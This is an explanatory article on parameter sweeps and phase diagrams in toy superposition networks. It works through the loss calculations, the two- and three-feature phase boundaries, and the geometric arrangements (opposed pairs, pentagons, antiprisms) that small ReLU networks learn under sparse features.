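# Parameter Sweeps and Phase Diagrams in Toy Superposition Networks: What Is Learned by Manipulating Them

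## The small network and the settings researchers vary

Toy superposition networks are very small neural networks that researchers train on invented data to study how a network stores information when space is limited. A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of simple units (neurons), and training sets the strengths of the connections between them. In a toy superposition network, the input has more separate properties (features) than the middle layer has numbers to hold them (dimensions). Researchers train many such networks, changing one or two settings from one to the next, and compare the results. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work internally.

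### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The work grew out of a puzzle about much larger networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the image classifier InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Many neurons had a clear meaning, such as curves at a particular angle or dog heads. But one neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which had no property in common. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make a network's connections much harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations.

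The same network contained a hint about the cause. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer had no such neuron and instead spread the car signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. The researchers called this mixing of signals superposition. They suggested that it happens because it saves neurons, and that a later layer can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two do not appear together. Although a space of m dimensions holds only m directions at right angles to each other, the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with m, which leaves room for superposition.

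A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two features start on separate neurons and are then both rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Random initialization can also leave several features on one neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Nobody has measured how much superposition, rotation and initialization each contribute to polysemanticity in a real trained model.

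In 2022, nobody had yet shown beyond doubt that a network trained in the ordinary way would use superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show this in a network small enough to inspect completely.

### The network, step by step

Showing that a network stores more features than it has dimensions requires knowing what the features are, and nobody knows this for a real network. Even the word "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues defined it, slightly circularly, as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They therefore imagined such a large network, made up its activations, and tested whether a smaller network could store and reconstruct them.

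The invented data reflect guesses that most real features are rare (few words in a text refer to Martin Luther King), that features far outnumber neurons, and that some features matter more than others for the task.

**The input** is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Researchers often find it easier to use the density p = 1 − S, the probability that a feature is active. In the basic experiments, all features have the same density and occur independently. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the uniform distribution is arbitrary and that others would have been just as natural.

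**The squeeze** multiplies x by a table of numbers W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column i of the table, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature i. If feature 3 is 0.8, feature 7 is 0.2 and the rest are zero, h is 0.8 W₃ + 0.2 W₇.

**The readout** uses the same table turned on its side, adds an adjustable constant bᵢ (the bias) for each feature, and applies ReLU:

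x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. Written out for a single feature, the readout is

x′ᵢ = ReLU( ‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the feature's own signal, scaled by the squared length of its direction. The sum in the middle is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with this one's. If all directions are at right angles to each other, the products Wᵢ·Wⱼ are zero and there is no interference.

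**The loss** is the squared error between input and output, with a weight Iᵢ, the importance, on each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Training starts from random values of W and b and adjusts them over and over, in small steps, so that this loss goes down.

With n = 20 and m = 5, the network has only 120 adjustable parameters. Researchers still use the same architecture, and in *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained it with 10,000 equally important features.

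A small example shows what the readout can and cannot recover. Three features are represented in two dimensions by directions of length 1, set 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. The biases are zero. If only the first feature is active, with the value 1, the readout before ReLU is 1, −½ and −½. ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, and the output is exactly right. If two features are active, each with the value 1, the readout is ½, ½ and −1, so ReLU leaves the right two features at half their true values. If all three are active and equal, the directions cancel and h is zero, as it is for an empty input. Shi and colleagues point out that no readout of any kind could tell those two inputs apart.

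*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same triangle to store colours, with one direction each for red, green and blue. A dark red and a medium salmon then map to the same point in the plane. This encoding works for colours mixed from at most two of the three primaries, but salmon contains all three.

### What the settings control

Researchers can vary four settings. The density, p, controls how often features are active at the same time. An input with n features has np active on average, so 20 features at a density of 0.1 give about two at a time. Importance sets how heavily an error on one feature is weighted relative to an error on another. The other two settings are n itself and m, the number of hidden dimensions available to represent the features.

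In a parameter sweep, researchers train many networks that differ only in one or two of these settings and compare the results. A phase diagram is a map with two settings as its axes, where each point shows the kind of solution that training produced with those settings. Elhage and colleagues drew their first one for two features sharing one dimension. Researchers can't run this sort of sweep on a real language model, because they can't make every feature of English ten times rarer while keeping everything else the same.

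Researchers hold some choices fixed while they vary the settings, including the independence of the features, the ReLU, and the use of one matrix W both to compress the features and to reconstruct them. A result can depend on any of these choices.

### Twenty features in five dimensions

Elhage and colleagues began with n = 20 and m = 5. They set the importance of feature i to 0.7^i, so each feature counts 70 percent as much as the one before it, and the last counts about 1/900 as much as the first. They trained several of these networks at different sparsities. For comparison, they also trained a linear network that was identical except that it had no ReLU at the end.

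The researchers examined the 20-by-20 table WᵀW to see what a network had learned. Its entries are the dot products Wᵢ·Wⱼ of the features' directions. A feature is fully represented if its direction has length near 1 and absent if the length is near 0. To measure how much a feature shares its dimension with others, they projected every other feature's direction onto its own and summed the squares. Zero means no sharing. A value of 1 or more means some combination of other features can activate the feature's readout as strongly as the feature itself does.

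At every sparsity, the linear network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. This is close to principal component analysis, the standard statistical method for compressing data into a few directions. For each dropped feature, the network used the bias to output the average value.

The ReLU network found the same solution when every feature was always active. As the inputs grew sparser, it represented more features than it had dimensions. It first added less important features, arranging them in antipodal pairs, in which two features lie on one line and point in opposite directions, while the most important features kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, all the represented features overlapped with others, some of the overlaps were positive, and the biases had become negative.

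An even smaller network, which is easier to picture, goes through the same sequence. It has five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. With dense inputs, it represented two features at right angles and left out the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it represented four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90 percent it represented all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also tested a larger network, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importance falling more gently, and describe the result as essentially a rescaled version of the first picture.

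The result is easy to reproduce. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated these first experiments from a draft of the paper, using their own code. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, also repeated them and reported identical findings. A bug in one laboratory's code is therefore not a plausible explanation for the result.

### Benefit against interference

Why should one ReLU make such a difference? The linear network is the place to start, because its loss has a simple form. Its bias can take care of the average values, and what remains comes from the features varying around their averages. Since the features are independent and all vary by the same amount, the expected loss is that common variance multiplied by

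Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

Elhage and colleagues adapted these two terms from work on linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues. The first, which they call feature benefit, shrinks as a direction's length approaches 1. The second, interference, grows with every overlap. Once five directions fill five dimensions, a sixth has to overlap with some of them, and in a linear network the benefit of adding it never exceeds the interference it adds.

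The formula also explains why sparsity doesn't affect which solution is best for the linear network. Density appears only in the variance, which multiplies the whole loss, so changing the density scales the loss without changing the best W. A single active feature is enough to produce both the benefit and the interference, so making features rarer reduces both in the same proportion.

ReLU breaks that proportion. To see how, sort the inputs by the number of active features and treat the loss as a sum of one part for each number. The part for empty inputs only penalizes positive biases. The part for inputs with exactly one active feature is the interesting one. When that feature has the value 1, it reads

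Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

These are the same two terms with a ReLU inside each. In the linear formula, an overlap of −½ adds as much to the loss as an overlap of +½, because squaring removes the sign. Here, ReLU sets the negative overlap to zero before the squaring, so it adds nothing. The triangle and the antipodal pair both depend on this. Their features interfere only when two or more are active at once, which happens with probability p² for any two given features. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to p, so halving the density halves the benefit but reduces the loss from interference to about a quarter.

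With twenty features, the share of non-empty inputs that have a single active feature rises quickly as density falls. It is about three in ten at a density of 0.1 and about nine in ten at 0.01, where the one-feature part of the loss dominates.

The same reasoning may explain why the less important features are the first to share a line. When two features on one line are active at once, the network reconstructs both less accurately, and the loss weights each error by that feature's importance.

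Positive overlaps do cause errors, which a negative bias can reduce. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions of length 1 have a dot product of about 0.31, so an active feature leaks into its neighbours' outputs. A negative bias pushes these leaks below zero, and ReLU then sets them to zero. The bias also weakens the true signals, and the network compensates with slightly longer directions.

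Later work has proved parts of this account, though only for networks altered to allow proofs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues kept the ReLU readout but made features either fully on or off, and required the output only to identify which features are active. They proved that, with well-spread directions and a suitable bias, this works with high probability even when the average number of active features is on the order of m / log n. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, kept the squared error but replaced ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. They measured how much the best network improves on an output of all zeros. For a linear network, or one whose directions do not overlap, the improvement is at most on the order of pm. With the cube, enough features and very sparse inputs, overlapping directions give an improvement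 on the order of pm³. Together, the theorems show that overlap has a real advantage, which depends on both sparsity and a nonlinear readout. Neither theorem covers the original network as Elhage and colleagues trained it, or guarantees that training will find the good arrangement.

The toy networks show that at least some networks use superposition when trained in the ordinary way. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study that searched for features inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, credits them only with showing that superposition "definitely occurs in at least some situations". Elhage and colleagues were similarly cautious, writing that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

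The antipodal pairs, the pentagon and the order in which features begin to share dimensions all came out of training, and they changed when the settings changed. Caution is still understandable, because researchers chose the sparsity, the surplus of features and their unequal importance by hand, and a sceptic can say that the networks only return what the experimenters assumed. The network was also not built as a model of InceptionV1 or any other existing system, and philosophers of science disagree about whether a model without such a target can teach anything about the world.

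## Two features in one dimension: varying importance and sparsity

Changing the density in a twenty-feature network affects how all twenty features are represented at once, and how each is represented depends on the others. That makes it hard to tell why a particular feature was dropped, shares a dimension or has one to itself. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied the smallest network with more features than hidden dimensions, which has two features and one hidden dimension (n = 2, m = 1). W is then a pair of numbers, [W₁, W₂], and the hidden layer holds the single number W₁x₁ + W₂x₂.

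The first feature had a fixed importance of 1. The researchers varied the importance of the second, which they call the "extra" feature, from 0.1 to 10, and the density shared by both features from 1 to 0.01. For each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured each point of the map by the length of the extra feature's direction and its overlap with the other feature's direction.

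Most of the map shows one of three outcomes. When inputs are dense, the network represents only the more important feature, so W is close to [1, 0] if the first feature matters more and [0, 1] if the extra feature does. When inputs are sparse enough, the network stores both features in opposite directions, as an antipodal pair ([1, −1]).

### Three losses by hand

This network is also small enough that one can calculate the expected loss of particular weights exactly, without training anything. Martin Wattenberg, one of the paper's authors, introduced this idea, and the paper calls the result a "toy model of the toy model". With all biases at zero, the calculation takes a few lines.

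For [1, 0], the first output is exactly right and the second is always zero, so the only error is x₂. An active feature is uniform between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3, and it is active with probability p. The expected loss is therefore I₂p/3, where I₂ is the extra feature's importance. For [0, 1], the roles are swapped and the loss is p/3.

The opposed pair needs a little more work. The hidden number is now x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.9 and x₂ is 0.4, the hidden number is 0.5, and the outputs after ReLU are 0.5 and 0. Both are wrong by 0.4. This holds in general: each output misses by the smaller of the two values, so the loss is (1 + I₂) times the average of min(x₁, x₂)². The smaller value is zero unless both features are active, which has probability p². When both are active, the chance that both exceed some number t is (1 − t)², so the smaller one has probability density 2(1 − t), and

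E[min(x₁, x₂)²] = ∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2(1/3 − 1/4) = 1/6

| Weights | What the network keeps | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | the first feature | I₂p/3 |
| [0, 1] | the extra feature | p/3 |
| [1, −1] | both, except when they coincide | (1 + I₂)p²/6 |

For I₂ up to 1, the contest is between ignoring the extra feature and storing the opposed pair. Their losses are equal at

p = 2I₂ / (1 + I₂)

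and the pair wins below that density. With I₂ = 0.1 the boundary lies at about 0.18, and with I₂ = 0.5 at about 0.67. With equal importance it reaches 1, so the pair beats the other two candidates unless the features are always active. Above I₂ = 1 the rival is [0, 1] and the boundary comes down again, as 2/(1 + I₂), to the same 0.18 at I₂ = 10. If importance runs along a logarithmic axis, the pair's territory is a symmetrical hill. At its summit, where I₂ and p are both 1, all three losses equal 1/3.

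The hill slopes because a collision also spoils the more important feature, so an unimportant feature is worth storing only if collisions are very rare. Less important features were the first to share in the larger networks for the same reason.

### What makes it a phase change

With I₂ fixed at 0.5, the opposed pair has a loss of 0.0025 at density p = 0.1, while ignoring the extra feature gives a loss of 0.0167. Both losses rise with density and are equal, at 0.111, when p = 2/3. At p = 0.9 the pair's loss is 0.20 and the loss from ignoring the extra feature is 0.15. The pair therefore gives the lowest available loss below p = 2/3, and ignoring the extra feature gives it above. This lowest loss is continuous at p = 2/3, but its slope drops from 1/3 to 1/6, and the extra feature's weight jumps from −1 to 0.

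Elhage and colleagues call this kink a first-order phase change. The term comes from physics, where a first-order transition such as melting appears as a jump in the first derivative of the free energy. Here the loss corresponds to the free energy. The analogy is limited, and Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that "we use 'phase change' in the generalized sense of 'discontinuous change'". The stricter physical sense concerns discontinuities that appear as a system grows infinitely large, and this network has only two weights.

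*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the same architecture but uses "transition" in two other senses: the sudden drops in loss while a single network trains, and a change in which solution a Bayesian analysis favours as the number of training examples grows. Neither is a boundary on a map of importance and density. The paper fixes density at its sparse extreme, with exactly one active feature in every input. This gives an exact formula for the loss, with biases included, for any number of features, but it removes the collisions that determine where the boundary lies in Wattenberg's calculation.

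The hand calculation can't show by itself that the best weights jump, because it compares just three fixed sets of weights at each point. The answer can only switch from one set to another, so the map will have sharp borders whatever the network is like. Showing a jump requires letting the weights take any value.

### The solution missing from the list

In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, solved the expected loss of the two-feature network exactly for every pair of weights, leaving out the biases. He treated inputs containing a zero separately, then replaced each ReLU by integrating only over the inputs for which its argument is positive. The result is a complete loss surface over W₁ and W₂, from which anyone can read off the minima.

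Many of the low points resembled the three candidates. But when inputs were dense and both features were important, McGrath found a different one, with W₁ and W₂ both close to 1/√2, so that the two features point in the same direction. He called this the "confused feature" regime. Both outputs equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so they don't show which feature was present.

It seems an odd thing for a network to learn. Why would it beat the opposed pair? With dense inputs both features are usually active, and their average is then a fair guess at each. The two outputs miss by (x₁ − x₂)/2 in opposite directions. With I₂ = 1, the expected loss works out as the variance of a single feature,

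p/3 − p²/4

while the opposed pair costs p²/3. The confused solution is better once p exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. The margin is not small, either. At p = 1 all three listed candidates cost 1/3, and the unlisted one costs 1/12.

So the top of the hill in the hand-drawn map, where the three regions appeared to meet, belongs to none of them. A diagram built from candidate solutions shows only which of the listed candidates is best at each point, and there is no way to tell from the three formulas that a fourth is missing. The authors replied that they "hadn't realized" such a solution was possible without correlated features. Merging is an obvious solution for features that tend to occur together, but these features are independent.

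A fuller derivation followed in 2023, in slides for a conference talk on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, worked through the case of equal importance without biases (TMS stands for the title of the 2022 paper). The confused solution and the opposed pair are both local minima at every sparsity short of empty inputs, meaning that a small change to the weights in any direction makes the loss worse. The best opposed weights are also not exactly 1 and −1. With S for the sparsity, their size is

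√( (3 + 5S) / (2(1 + 3S)) )

which is about 1.05 when each feature is active half the time and 1.22 when both are always active. Longer weights make up for some of the signal that is lost when the two features subtract from each other. The correction moves the switch only slightly, from a density of 0.571 to 0.582. At the switch the best weights change from equal signs to opposite signs, with nothing in between, so this jump survives even though the weights are free. Gerraty also calls it a first-order transition.

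### How far the missing solution depends on the missing bias

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks with biases, which removes any advantage McGrath's confused solution has over ignoring one feature. When the bias supplies the ignored feature's average value, p/2, the loss from ignoring it falls from I₂p/3 to I₂(p/3 − p²/4). The confused solution's loss is (1 + I₂)/2 times (p/3 − p²/4), which is the same when the features are equally important and higher when the second is less important. Averaging the two features in effect lets a network without biases approximate a typical value, and a bias does this at least as well.

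This doesn't make the original list complete, because the zero-bias calculation leaves out the option of ignoring the feature and outputting its average. With that option included, an opposed pair with zero biases wins only below p = 4I₂/(2 + 5I₂). This lowers the threshold from 0.18 to 0.16 at I₂ = 0.1, at the edge of the map, but from 1 to 0.57 at equal importance, in the middle.

The distribution of the synthetic feature values matters about as much. Shi and colleagues analyze the same two-feature case with features that are either fully on or off. When both are on, the opposed pair loses both completely, whereas with uniform values the larger one partly survives. At equal importance, and with a dropped feature read as zero, the opposed pair beats dropping a feature only when the density p is below 1/2. With uniform values, it did so at every density below 1. Shi and colleagues point out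 that zero is not the best guess for a dropped feature, and using the average instead lowers the boundary to 1/3.

The position of the boundary thus depends on the distribution, the readout and the set of candidates, so we shouldn't expect 2I₂/(1 + I₂) to give the boundary in a language model. The contrast between p and p² holds under all these variations, so there is always some density below which the opposed pair is better, however unimportant the extra feature is.

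### Smooth transitions and the blurred region

In the map of trained networks, the colours blend near the point where the three regions meet. McGrath's loss surfaces suggested that this happens because, for some settings, the lowest point moves gradually across the plane of weights as the sparsity changes, so networks trained at neighbouring densities end up with slightly different weights. The switch between the opposed pair and the confused solution, however, appeared to be discontinuous. The map therefore contains both gradual and discontinuous transitions, and only the discontinuous kind is a "phase change" in the paper's sense.

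Without biases, the listed candidate [1, 0] is roughly right but is not an actual minimum. Raising the second weight from 0 to a small positive number ε makes the extra feature's output about εx₁, which is a slightly better guess than zero when both features are active. This lowers the loss by about εI₂p²/2, while the damage to the first feature grows as ε² and is negligible when ε is small. The best weight is therefore a little above zero and rises gradually with density and importance. A suitable bias removes this gain because the features are independent, so x₁ does not help predict how far x₂ is from its average.

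McGrath's explanation of the blur is plausible but not quite proved, because it comes from a network without biases and the blurred map comes from networks with them. Averaging over networks could also add to the blur. McGrath found settings where the loss surface has two separate minima, even after counting mirror images (W and −W) as one. He noted that near a transition the better minimum can have a much smaller basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which training leads to it). If six of nine networks reach one minimum and three reach the other, their average is an intermediate colour that describes none of them.

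The colouring can also mislead. Because the overlap measure is a square, two features pointing the same way also register as overlapping, at 1/2 instead of the 1 for an opposed pair. A reader could mistake this confused solution for a weak version of the opposed pair, but it does nearly the opposite, merging features that usually occur together, whereas the opposed pair separates features that rarely do.

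Elhage and colleagues gave the sharpness of the boundary as a reason to hope that superposition can be removed. Superposition is entirely absent on one side of a sharp boundary, and it might be possible to push a network there. If superposition only faded as the settings changed, researchers could reduce it but perhaps never eliminate it. The two-feature results support this argument where the extra feature is not represented or has the dimension to itself. They don't show how much performance a large network would lose by crossing the boundary.

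### Three features in two dimensions

One dimension allows only a few arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues repeated the sweep with three features and two dimensions (n = 3, m = 2). Two features have importance 1, and the third, now the extra feature, has importance I₃. Because W maps three dimensions to two, it has to lose one direction of the input, and Elhage and colleagues name each solution by that direction. Losing [0, 0, 1] means that changing the third feature alone leaves the hidden layer unchanged, so the network ignores that feature. Losing [0, 1, 1] means that raising the second and third features by the same amount leaves the hidden layer unchanged, which happens when the two are represented in opposite directions.

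The paper compares four candidates. If the biases are zero and the directions have length 1, the candidates' losses follow from the two-feature results, because a feature at right angles to the others adds no error.

| Direction lost | Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0, 1] | extra feature ignored | I₃p/3 |
| [1, 0, 0] | one of the other features ignored | p/3 |
| [0, 1, 1] | extra feature opposed to another | (1 + I₃)p²/6 |
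| [1, 1, 0] | the other two opposed, extra feature alone | p²/3 |

For I₃ below 1, the network again ignores the extra feature at high density and stores it in an opposed pair below p = 2I₃/(1 + I₃). A new border appears at I₃ = 1. Above it, the extra feature is the most important of the three, and the arrangement with the lowest loss gives it its own dimension and makes the other two share one. This border is vertical on the map because both losses contain p², so the density cancels out. A feature can therefore leave superposition by becoming more important than the others, without becoming more frequent. With zero biases, ignoring one of the other two features is never better than opposing them. If the ignored feature's bias supplies its average value, ignoring it gives a lower loss above p = 4/7.

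Elhage and colleagues mention a fifth candidate that they did not consider, which loses [1, 1, 1]. It places all three features in joint superposition, and with equal importance it is the 120-degree triangle. McGrath's discovery is a reason to check this omission, and the check is short for very sparse inputs. Suppose two features are active, with values a and b, and a is larger. In the triangle, the output for a misses by b/2 and the output for b misses by b or a/2, whichever is smaller. The squared errors average 1/24 and 1/12, or 1/8 together. Any of the three possible pairs can cause this error, so the total is 3p²/8. The solution with one opposed pair makes a larger error, but only for one of the three pairs, so its total is p²/3. The opposed pair is slightly better, so leaving out the triangle does not change the phase diagram where importance is equal and inputs are very sparse.

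With on/off features, the order reverses. When two features in the triangle are active, each is reconstructed at half its value, for a total loss of 3p²/2, while the opposed pair has a loss of 2p². Elsewhere in the paper, Elhage and colleagues call the equilateral triangle the optimal strategy for three equally important and sparse features. By this arithmetic, that is true for on/off features but not for the uniform features they trained on, at least when inputs are very sparse and biases are zero.

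### Repeating the sweep

The evidence for the phase diagram is that different methods gave similar results. Chris Olah ran the training experiments with help from Nelson Elhage, and Wattenberg calculated a similar layout without training a network. Of the researchers who independently repeated the paper's first experiments, McGrath and Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research also reproduced the phase diagrams. Sachan found that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. Together these results show that, for this network and these data, importance and density jointly determine whether a feature is dropped, shares a dimension or has one to itself, and that at least some of the borders are abrupt. They do not show exactly where the borders are.

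Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) later repeated the sweep in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, varying importance from 0.1 to 3 and sparsity from 0.1 to 1. They covered both of the original sizes and added three features in one dimension. At each point they kept the best of ten networks instead of averaging, so a mixture of different solutions could not have softened the borders. The ordinary network showed "a clear phase change" in every case.

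Chaudhari and colleagues were mainly interested in the mixture of experts, an architecture that many large language models use. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which experts process each input. They gave each expert as many hidden dimensions as the ordinary network had, and the router selected one expert per input. The sharp borders disappeared. With two experts, some of the maps still resembled those of the ordinary network, but the transitions were more gradual. In several of them, at sparsities between roughly 0.48 and 0.7, neighbouring points showed a mixture of ignored, shared and dedicated features.

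In each case, one expert specialized in the most important feature. With two features and one dimension per expert, the network also kept the extra feature in much of the dense region where an ordinary network drops it, because a second expert could represent it. The abrupt choice between keeping and dropping a feature therefore depends on both the sparsity of the data and whether all inputs have to pass through the same few dimensions.

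## Four hundred identical features: plateaus, polygons and polyhedra

In the sweeps with two and three features, a feature was absent, shared a dimension or had one to itself. With more features, sharing can take many forms. To see which ones appear, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 features (n) and 30 hidden dimensions (m). They gave every feature in a network the same importance and density, a setup they call uniform superposition, and varied only the density from one network to the next. Since the 400 features are statistically identical, any difference between them in a trained network comes from how they share the space.

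Elhage and colleagues report that the value of n makes no difference as long as it is much larger than m, and that doubling m doubles the number of features the network represents.

They needed a quick way to count represented features, and used the squared Frobenius norm of W, written ‖W‖²_F, which is the sum of the squares of all its entries. It is also the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. Since these lengths are near 1 for represented features and near 0 for dropped ones, the total is roughly the number of represented features. Dividing the number of dimensions by it gives the dimensions per feature:

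D* = m / ‖W‖²_F

Nelson Elhage found that as the inputs become sparser and more features fit in, this number plateaus at 1 and at 1/2 instead of falling smoothly. At 1, the network holds about 30 features in its 30 dimensions. At 1/2, it holds about 60, which the researchers found arranged in antipodal pairs, one pair to a dimension, over a wide range of densities. Elhage and colleagues note a very vague resemblance to the fractional quantum Hall effect, where an electrical property of a thin layer of material stays fixed at particular fractions while the magnetic field changes.

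### How much of a dimension one feature has

D* is an average over the whole network, and an average of 1/2 could hide many different arrangements. Chris Olah therefore introduced a measure for a single feature, the feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator is the sum of the squared projections of all features, including feature i itself, onto that direction. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0.

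The simple shapes are easy to work out. In an opposed pair with directions of length 1, each feature contributes 1 to its own sum and its partner contributes (−1)² = 1, so the dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the triangle, the dot product of any two directions is −½, and each feature has two partners:

1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3

In the pentagon, a feature has two neighbours 72 degrees away, with a dot product of 0.309, and two more features 144 degrees away, with a dot product of −0.809. The squares are 0.095 and 0.655, so

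1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 2/5

Lengthening all the directions by the same factor scales the numerator and denominator equally, so these fractions also hold for the slightly longer directions that networks learn when their biases are negative.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Positive overlaps per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | none |
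| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | none |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | none |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | two |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | four |

In every row, the dimensionality is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. This holds whenever the feature directions are equally long and spread evenly enough that no direction in their space receives more total projection than any other.

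When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature in every network of the sweep, the points gathered on lines at these five fractions and at 0, with far fewer in between. They compare this to ice, which is one phase of water but has many crystal structures. Similarly, sharing a dimension is a single outcome in the two-feature map but takes several distinct arrangements in this sweep. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the dimensionality plot, and Sachan reproduced the results on uniform superposition.

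There is no line at 1, even though the average, D*, has a plateau there. With dense inputs and identical features, all 30-dimensional subspaces of the 400-dimensional feature space work equally well, so training has no reason to pick one that contains 30 whole features. A typical subspace contains a little of every feature. The individual dimensionalities then average 30/400, or 0.075, while D* is still 1. D* therefore can't be used to tell whether any particular feature has its own dimension.

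A fraction doesn't identify a shape either. The corners of a cube also have a dimensionality of 3/8, and rotating the cube's top face by 45 degrees turns it into a square antiprism without changing that number. The rotation does change the positive overlaps, whose squares add up to 0.33 per feature in the cube and 0.26 in the antiprism. When a single feature is active, the errors come from positive overlaps, which would explain why the networks learn the antiprism rather than the cube.

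### Spreading points on a sphere

The square antiprism appears in chemistry because it solves a problem the physicist J. J. Thomson posed in 1904, which was to find how electrons that repel each other would settle on the surface of a sphere. Four electrons form a tetrahedron, and eight form a square antiprism rather than a cube.

Elhage and colleagues derived the connection from the part of the loss that covers inputs with exactly one active feature. Suppose that the represented features all have directions of length 1, that there is a fixed number of them, and that the biases are zero. The benefit of representing them is then constant, and only interference remains:

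Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Each direction is a point on a sphere, and minimizing this sum means spreading the points out. This differs from Thomson's problem, where electrons repel each other at any distance, because two directions add nothing to the sum once they are at least 90 degrees apart.

The solutions contain shapes from two- and three-dimensional space, although a sphere in 30 dimensions could hold extremely complicated arrangements. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the 30-dimensional solutions are mostly tegum products, which combine shapes of one, two or three dimensions at right angles to each other. The solution for five electrons is a small example. It is a triangular bipyramid, with three points around the equator and one at each pole, so it combines a triangle with an opposed pair. Five features arranged this way in three dimensions would have an average dimensionality of 3/5, but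 the sweep shows no line there. It shows features at 2/3 together with features at 1/2, because each feature has the dimensionality of the smaller shape it belongs to.

The form of the repulsion explains much of this splitting. A set of directions with no positive overlaps causes no errors on inputs with one active feature. By a standard result in linear algebra, any such set separates into groups at right angles to each other, and a group that spans d dimensions has at most d + 1 directions. The symmetrical groups that reach this maximum are the pair, the triangle, the tetrahedron and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The pair holds the most features per dimension, so 30 dimensions can hold at most 60 features without positive overlap, and only 30 pairs at right angles to each other reach that number.

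To represent more than two features per dimension, a network must have positive overlaps between features and use negative biases to suppress the resulting leaks. Each feature can also collide with more of the others, four in a pentagon compared with one in an opposed pair. Both drawbacks help explain why the plateau at 1/2 is so wide. Features interfere only within their own group, and Elhage and colleagues suspect that groups stay small because interference from many features at once could be especially damaging.

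### Why the dimensionalities add up to m

In their sweep, Elhage and colleagues noticed that the dimensionalities of all features add up to about m when the features are packed efficiently "in some sense". Fred Zhang, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained this in a comment published with the paper, using a quantity from numerical linear algebra called the leverage score. For feature i, it is

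τᵢ = max over x of (Wᵢ·x)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ·x)²

The leverage score of feature i is the largest share of the total squared projection that the feature contributes along any direction x in the hidden space. It lies between 0 and 1, and the scores of all features add up to the rank of W, which is m if the feature directions span the hidden space.

Feature dimensionality is the same ratio with x fixed as the feature's own direction, so it can't exceed the leverage score, and the dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. They reach m only if each feature's share is largest in its own direction. For example, two directions of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart in a plane each have a dimensionality of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8, for a total of only 1.6, although together they span two dimensions. Zhang pointed out that the two quantities are nearly equal when the directions are well spread.

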